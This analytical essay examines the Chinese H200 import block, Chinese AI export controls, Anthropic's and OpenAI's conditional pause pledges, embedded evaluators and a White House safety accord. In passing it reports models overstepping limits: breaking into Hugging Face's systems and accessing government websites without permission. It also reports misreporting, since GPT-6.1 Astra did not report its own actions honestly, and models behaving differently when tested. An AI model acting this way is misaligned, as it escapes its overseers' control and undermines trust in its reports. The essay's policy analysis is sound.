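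An unwritten instruction is easy to reverse because there is nothing to repeal. An official calls the companies back, or the brokers learn that they may file the papers after all. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the policy has changed or officials had always intended to make an exception. In late January, Reuters reported that Beijing would admit several hundred thousand chips. Officials might have abandoned the block of two weeks earlier, or they might have been using exemptions to it, since one source had said in mid-January that they were discussing some for universities and research.

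Washington can also change policy quickly. BIS issued its January rule without prior notice or public comment, and the rule took effect on publication. But BIS had to publish it, so Nvidia, Congress and Beijing could all read the new policy on the same day.

A buyer can't rely on a spoken permission either. The total was several hundred thousand chips in January. By July it had shrunk, possibly to under 200,000 according to The Information, and no Chinese official had to announce a cut.

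### Bargaining, protection or disagreement

Reuters wrote in January that Beijing's motives were unclear. Beijing might want to ban the H200 to help domestic chip companies flourish, might still be deciding, or might be seeking an advantage in talks with Washington.

An undeclared block would be useful in bargaining, because Beijing could lift it without appearing to give in. The obvious demand would be for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump has never agreed to sell to China. Bargaining would also explain why the spring guidance followed a change on the American side. But no Chinese demand has become public, and Beijing did not promptly release the chips after Trump visited in May with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The case for bargaining would be much stronger if Beijing let in the Hong Kong stockpile soon after an American concession.

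An effort to protect Chinese chipmakers fits the details better. In December, sources told Reuters that Chinese chips were better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. The July guidance reportedly allowed H200s for training and favoured Chinese processors for inference. A proposal reported in December would have required buyers to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 purchase. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that China is using informal guidance to steer users towards domestic alternatives.

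This policy is expensive for China's AI companies. By the end of October, according to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Those prices gave the government a strong reason to decide quickly, so the lack of a written answer seems deliberate.

This explanation does not account well for the more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered. Their combined list price is above $35 billion, so if Beijing lets them all in, it will be admitting Nvidia products worth about twice as much as the H200s held in Hong Kong. CNA reports only the orders, though, not whether customs will admit the cards. That decision would help test the explanation, as would seeing whether import allowances fall as Huawei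 and its Chinese competitors produce more.

There is less evidence of disagreement among agencies. The planning agency, the industry ministry and customs were all involved in the decision, officials held emergency meetings in December, and the reported policy changed direction twice between mid-January and May. Different agencies may have wanted different things, but a single leadership making up its mind could have produced the same sequence, and none of the sources describes one agency overruling another. Two ministries giving a company incompatible instructions at the same time would be good evidence of a split.

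Chinese officials may also fear tampering. That would explain their caution about chips that pass through American territory, and they cited security when they turned companies against the H20. It doesn't easily explain why they would let the country's leading AI companies train models on the H200, unless they thought tampering posed little danger in training.

Protection therefore looks like the main motive by the summer, though bargaining may have affected the timing. The vagueness of December and January may have been ordinary indecision, but that explanation became less plausible after Beijing went most of a year without publishing a rule.

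### What Nvidia and Washington did

Nvidia prepared for approval without depending on it. In December, it told Chinese clients that it aimed to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February and would add production capacity, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Because those chips already existed, a refusal would have cost Nvidia little. Adding capacity was riskier, and Nvidia planned to open orders for it only in the second quarter.

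Anonymous sources also told Reuters that Nvidia wanted Chinese buyers to pay in advance, which would have shifted the risk of a Chinese ban onto the buyers. A Nvidia spokesperson denied this in a statement quoted in All About Industries' *H200 in China*, saying the company "would never ask customers to pay for products they do not receive".

The Hong Kong stockpile suggests that somebody expected approval, since stored processors lose value as newer ones come out. According to CSIS, Nvidia produced and shipped the H200 in stops and starts because it couldn't tell how many chips either government would allow.

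On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company's forecast included no licensed Hopper products for China and that "we are no longer shipping" them there. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast shows that Nvidia was unwilling to count on the revenue. It is better evidence of what the company believed than a remark to the press would be, because investors can sue if a forecast misleads them.

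Nvidia may have stopped supplying the H200 to China for reasons other than Beijing's resistance. Report's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* (2026) says Kress also told CNBC that Nvidia no longer supplied the chip to anyone, anywhere, so the company may have been finished with an ageing product. Pressure in Washington was growing too. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that, the day before the investor call, BIS issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres abroad. Huang, the most vocal advocate of exports to China, had left the company the previous week.

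The US government knew early on that Beijing might refuse the H200. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the chip, as Bloomberg noted in its report on the January rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). BIS issued the rule anyway. This was reasonable if officials thought Beijing might change its mind, and they had little to lose if it didn't.

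Kessler's July testimony was convenient for the administration because the word "minimal" could reassure members of Congress who feared that the chips would help China's military. But the reports suggest that Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. In November, three people told The Information that Kessler had been pressing his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, he was trying to increase the exports he had described to Congress as minimal. His statement could still be true, but the low export figure was poor evidence of a restrictive policy.

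Beijing also received mixed signals in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. BIS reopened H200 sales that month, while interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips grew in Congress. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the supply might not last, since Washington had cut it off before.

### Chinese limits on Chinese models

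Beijing was more explicit about the technology it sells. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded. It was unclear whether or when any limits would begin.

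The ministry largely confirmed the plan on 16 October, when it and the science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that 23 of them concern AI. It also gives the ministry's reasons, including the risk that hostile groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. The public had until 15 November to comment.

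According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft sets thresholds of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg story, appears to apply the two-trillion threshold only to models trained on "important data", whereas Shivam treats such data as a separate reason for control.

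Under China's draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US order against Anthropic's models in June had cut off that kind of use. The draft focuses on transfers of the technology itself, including model weights, but exempts technology that developers have already made public.

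Beijing probably put its controls on AI exports in writing because many companies have to work out whether their own technology is covered. But it could stop H200 imports by speaking to customs agents and a few large buyers. Since the government can publish detailed thresholds when it needs to, its silence on chip imports looks more like a choice.

Some uncertainty remained after publication. Companies had to begin registering exports at once, before the list was final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and notes that registration also applies to anything else the commerce ministry later specifies. On 25 October, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that the two developers had clearance to take their models abroad. The news came from an account linked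 to the state broadcaster.

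## Developers' conditional promises to pause or withhold a model

Well before US officials asked them to hold back a model, Anthropic and OpenAI had each voluntarily promised to do so under certain conditions. Anthropic made its promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes a passage requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still barred the company from training or deploying a potentially catastrophic model without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

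The value of such a promise depends on what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, what the company must then do, what releases the company from that obligation, and how much of this an outsider can see. The breakdown below applies these five questions to the main promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025.

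| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Required action | What releases the company | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic | Delay development and deployment as needed | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believing that it has a significant lead | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |
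| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Anthropic | Delay as needed | Matching those competitors' safety measures, as far as it can tell | The same reports |
| OpenAI, High level | A model reaches the High capability threshold | OpenAI, with recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group | Don't deploy the model | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risks | OpenAI's announcements and the released model's behaviour |
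| OpenAI, Critical level | A model reaches the Critical threshold during development | The same | Also safeguard the development work, whatever the release plans | The same standard, applied to development | OpenAI's announcements, but little of the work itself |

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic dropped its broader pledge on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as Version 3.0. The new version still commits Anthropic to delaying development, but only in two situations that depend on its competitors. PC Gamer therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that softer language had replaced the explicit references to pausing.

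Both situations involve a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the normal overall gain is ninefold, and the gain in one year would have to reach about 81-fold (9 × 9).

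Strong hacking skills alone don't make a model highly capable in this sense, so the delay clauses do not explain why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that a dramatic boost from AI tools would not count if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that whatever had offset the boost so far might continue to do so. That is a sensible forecast, but the clarification lets a developer automate much of its research before either clause applies.

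The clause for when Anthropic leads is harder to enter than to leave. It applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and it stops applying once the company no longer believes that its lead is significant. Because competitors keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence and will easily find reasons for doubt. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant".

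If a competitor is three months behind and takes few precautions, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so neither clause requires a delay. Anthropic was worried about roughly this case when it rewrote the policy. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. In April, Anthropic added that it may consider pausing even where the clauses do not apply.

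This defence is reasonable because a company can control the risk from its own models, but the public cares about the total risk, which might hardly change if one company paused alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, started from a rather negative reaction to the rewrite but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safety measure if it is better and costs no more to implement, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

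A pause by one developer might lead others to pause too. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* on how good practices spread through the industry. Amodei says that recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. But a competitor would have to give up far more to copy a pause than to copy most practices.

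Anthropic decides both whether it leads and whether it has lost that lead, so the promise hardly ties its hands in Fearon's sense. A regulator who sees Anthropic go ahead with a highly capable model can't tell whether the company has broken its promise or concluded that a competitor has caught up, and the delay clause does not require it to announce that conclusion.

Anthropic has accepted some checks. It must discuss the competition in its next Risk Report if it believes the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. But the public may get a redacted version, possibly months after the decision.

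The law adds little to Anthropic's delay clauses, because the company addresses statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on internal use of models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices Anthropic has made, including delaying Mythos. These choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back, but the policy did not require them.

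Anthropic could also get out of the older pledge by rewriting the policy, which it eventually did. A narrow promise that a company will keep may be more valuable than a broad one it will abandon under pressure, but outsiders can rely on the narrow promise only if they know when it applies.

### OpenAI's adjustment for a careless competitor

OpenAI attached a different exit to its framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first:

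- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The case for loosening OpenAI's safeguards is clearest with hacking. If a competitor's public model will write a working attack for anyone who asks, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. OpenAI's stricter safeguards would then bring little protection, while defenders who prefer its model would lose a useful tool. This argument depends on the competitor's model being about as capable and as easy to obtain. Otherwise, loosening the safeguards would give attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

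Outsiders can check this provision more easily than Anthropic's lead condition. Its trigger is a release, which anyone can see, and OpenAI would break its word if it made the adjustment silently. But OpenAI still decides whether the competitor's safeguards are comparable and whether any added risk is meaningful. The promise to stay more protective also sets a low minimum, because the least careful developer determines it. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards almost to that developer's level as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

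Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when OpenAI introduced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI needed that response sixteen months later.

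### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework imposes duties only on models that have reached that level, but OpenAI tightened its controls anyway. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

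OpenAI was therefore revising its rules when it might already have had a Critical model. The changes it announced were restrictive, although a company in that position could easily write rules to suit its model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter limits on network access and permissions, and tighter sandboxes (the isolated environments in which developers test models). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

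In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. The phrase "cannot rule out" had left OpenAI free to decide either way, but ordinary uncertainty explains the wording better than strategy does, because OpenAI ran more tests and within 25 days settled on the less convenient answer.

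The release began two days later. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that a limited number of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The model would refuse advanced security work, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits gradually for vetted specialists through its Daybreak programme.

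For a model at the "Critical" level, OpenAI had promised only to minimise the risks sufficiently, not to keep the model to itself, and it decides what is sufficient. The company had been strengthening its safeguards for almost four weeks, so two days is less hasty than it looks.

Anyone with access to the public model could ask it for an exploit and see whether it refused, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before release. It was much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards during the model's development, a requirement that the Critical level adds.

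### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also stopped some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Standart, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for two weeks on models meant for release. eWeek reported that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI says that run restarted on 28 August.

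A second pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. The condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, so only OpenAI could tell when it had been met.

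On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model wasn't quite up to standard. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and complex unattended tasks but worse at keeping to what users intended. It also did not always report its own actions honestly, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission when that could be dangerous. OpenAI said the training pause had not affected this model, so the pause and the cancelled release were separate decisions.

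Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that OpenAI called off the release, while Báo Quảng Ninh describes a postponement. OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model, which fits both accounts. A customer can't easily tell whether OpenAI gave up on a product or later sold a repaired version under another number.

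OpenAI had almost certainly resumed work by late November. In *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving newsletter, Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI had released models he calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. In a statement reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI refers to the September pause in the past tense and says it covered testing as well as training. The releases suggest that at least testing and the later stages of training had restarted. They are weaker evidence that the largest training runs had resumed, because OpenAI may have built the new models on a base model it trained before the pause. It is unclear when the pause ended and which safeguards made OpenAI confident enough to end it.

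OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework grade what a model can do, so they had little to do with the decision. The company was more cautious than its written thresholds required, which counts in its favour, but a competitor or regulator can't use them to predict when it will withhold a model again.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more general rule, under which OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI adds that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't guarantee that either body will examine a particular model.

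In the statement that RBC-Ukraine relayed, OpenAI also proposed joint limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't suffer commercially for waiting. OpenAI pointed out that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. OpenAI had just tried pausing alone, and its argument about such pauses is the same as Anthropic's.

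### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in an essay by Amodei. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These promises differ because a company that only delays training can still release models it has already finished.

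Most of the published detail suggests that the delay applies to training. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* refers to the release of a new Claude model, but the article says that the decision concerns pre-training and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company will judge for itself when to resume, as with OpenAI's September pause.

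Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur quotes no rule that required any of this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, had reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether that part was related to the delay.

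Six weeks is a substantial delay when, as Amodei put it, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. HuffPost Greece reports that shares in Anthropic, which had recently gone public, were up 8% after the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Because Anthropic now has public shareholders, a false account of its training schedule would also risk trouble with them, which makes the announcement somewhat more credible than it would have been a year earlier.

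### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could judge most of these promises better if someone independent saw the evidence the companies act on. Amodei accepted this in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

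Outsiders can learn something from the existing publications. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers some unreleased models and describes the review the company carries out before employees use a new one. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model and so hardly independent. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October the company had met its January 2027 goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as participants in its public bug-bounty programme. Readers can check the goal and the date, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

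Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face breach illustrates its main point well.

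By December, Anthropic had one substantial result. In October it had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The size of that speed-up bears directly on whether Anthropic has a highly capable model, and so on whether its delay clauses apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

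Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show a competitor how to do it. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

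OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
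| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

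These are serious evaluators, and Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a start, but he concluded that the agreements give them far less than employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what someone relying on a promise to pause would most want to know. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

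Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that when he saw outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a grievance against the company, but they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and knew how such access works.

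OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in September and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge. It could therefore claim to have kept the accord without saying whether it still accepted the pledge. The omission could be a deliberate retreat, but legal caution or a wish to begin with a pilot could explain it equally well.

Apollo's team was due to spend four months at OpenAI, so its work would run until at least mid-March 2027. On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators with employee-like access, which would leave companies less room to decide what such a pledge means.

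## The White House accord: voluntary promises with dates

The accord OpenAI cited when announcing its evaluators has one page of text and one page of signatures. President Trump posted it on Truth Social on 29 September 2026 as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

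Six executives signed alongside Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They were Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies develop their own AI models.

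### The four layers

The accord provides for four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
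- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

The repeated emphasis on fixing problems is sensible, because a company can know about a danger and still do nothing. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. Under the accord, such a warning should reach the board committee even if managers would rather release the product.

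The text leaves most of the details for later. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. They therefore choose their own auditors and also help decide what an audit must cover, whereas financial auditors in the United States work to published standards that their clients didn't write.

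### "Morally binding"

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". According to National Law Review, the document creates no regulatory requirement, imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no certification process. A signatory would not break any law merely by ignoring all four layers.

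The promise is still harder to deny than the approval of GPT-5.6 or anything in the unpublished review framework, because anyone can read the text and see who signed it. The companies can only dispute what it requires. A public signature may also tie a company's hands somewhat, in Fearon's sense. But a moral obligation falls most naturally on the person who made the promise, and a later chief executive might not feel personally bound by it.

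Trump did not sound likely to enforce the accord strictly. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and, according to Duball, said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If he meant outside inspectors, he was casting doubt on the accord's third layer, which depends on them.

The accord's vagueness looks more like unfinished work than a plan. The text is very short, the signatories openly put off writing the standards, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Its voluntary status is not hidden either. The phrase "morally binding", however, lets the President claim to have imposed something on the industry while he continues to oppose regulating it.

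### The dates agreed in December

On Thursday 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. The White House then announced the first deadlines. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the deadlines cover "four central goals" of a nonbinding accord, and the meeting "adds heft" to it. That assessment is fair, because deadlines make it possible to tell when a promise is overdue.

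The White House used different verbs for different promises. According to CNA, it wrote that each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord, but that the signatories "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards for their controls by the same day. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes the statement at length and gives the full wording of another promise, under which the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" by 31 December for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment.

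| Promise | Strength of the wording | What would clearly be a failure | What a company could do without clearly failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to do it | No team, or no auditor under contract, on 1 January | Hire an auditor for a narrow task that has not begun |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026 | They "agreed to announce" it | No announcement | Publish a timeline that runs for years |
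| Have minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | They "committed to" it | No standards on 1 February | Write down what the company already does |
| Hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to" do it | No attempt to arrange a meeting | Meet in March after a scheduling problem |

The board meeting would have been the easiest promise to judge, because the committee either meets by 31 January or doesn't, but the words "will aim to" let a company that misses the date reply that it tried. Outsiders would need its internal correspondence to show otherwise. The promise about standards uses a firmer verb, but its content is much vaguer. Nobody has said what the minimum is, and the word "internal" suggests that each company may set its own, so a company could meet the deadline with a two-page document.

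The softer verb could reflect either legal caution or a wish to be able to back out. Independent directors are supposed to supervise the executives, so the executives' representatives can't easily promise the White House what those directors will do. The wording is also the White House's own, so a company that fell short could say that officials had overstated what it agreed to.

None of the four deadlines requires working controls or a finished audit. By the end of the year, the companies only have to announce a plan for the technical controls that would prevent another Hugging Face breach, and each company then chooses its own dates.

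The auditor's job also seems to have changed between September and December. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating as intended, while the December statement has companies hire one "to monitor model safety". An auditor could satisfy the December wording by testing a model's behaviour thoroughly, without checking whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. OpenAI had signed its four evaluators before the meeting and could reasonably claim to have met this deadline already. Apollo Research's work on OpenAI's safeguards comes closest to the September description.

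According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed that audits of internal controls need standards. They may therefore hire auditors before agreeing on what the audits should measure.

Common standards would help the companies as well as the public. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the signing, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It has started publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of progress. Perplexity could help companies agree on which models need the strictest controls, but it can't show whether the controls work.

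### Who could act on a failure

The White House could criticise a company publicly or stop inviting it to meetings. To go further, it would need a legal power from outside the accord. The Commerce Department based its June order against Anthropic on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a late board meeting would not be evidence of that danger. An agency that buys AI services could write the accord's terms into its contracts and enforce them, but no such contract is publicly known.

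Officials may also be reluctant to declare a breach, since Trump has presented the accord as a reason not to regulate. The task force may not monitor compliance for long either. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has asked a council of presidential science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers three subjects, including "model control and accountability". That report could lead to a more permanent arrangement.

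The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has a firmer legal basis in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. This can include broken promises. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The first settlement carried no fine because the FTC generally has to obtain an order before it can seek penalties for this kind of deception.

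A company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls would be an obvious target for the FTC, unlike one that merely missed a date it had "aimed" for. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that he said could deal with bad actors in AI. The omission doesn't change the FTC's legal authority, but it may indicate how much enforcement the President wants.

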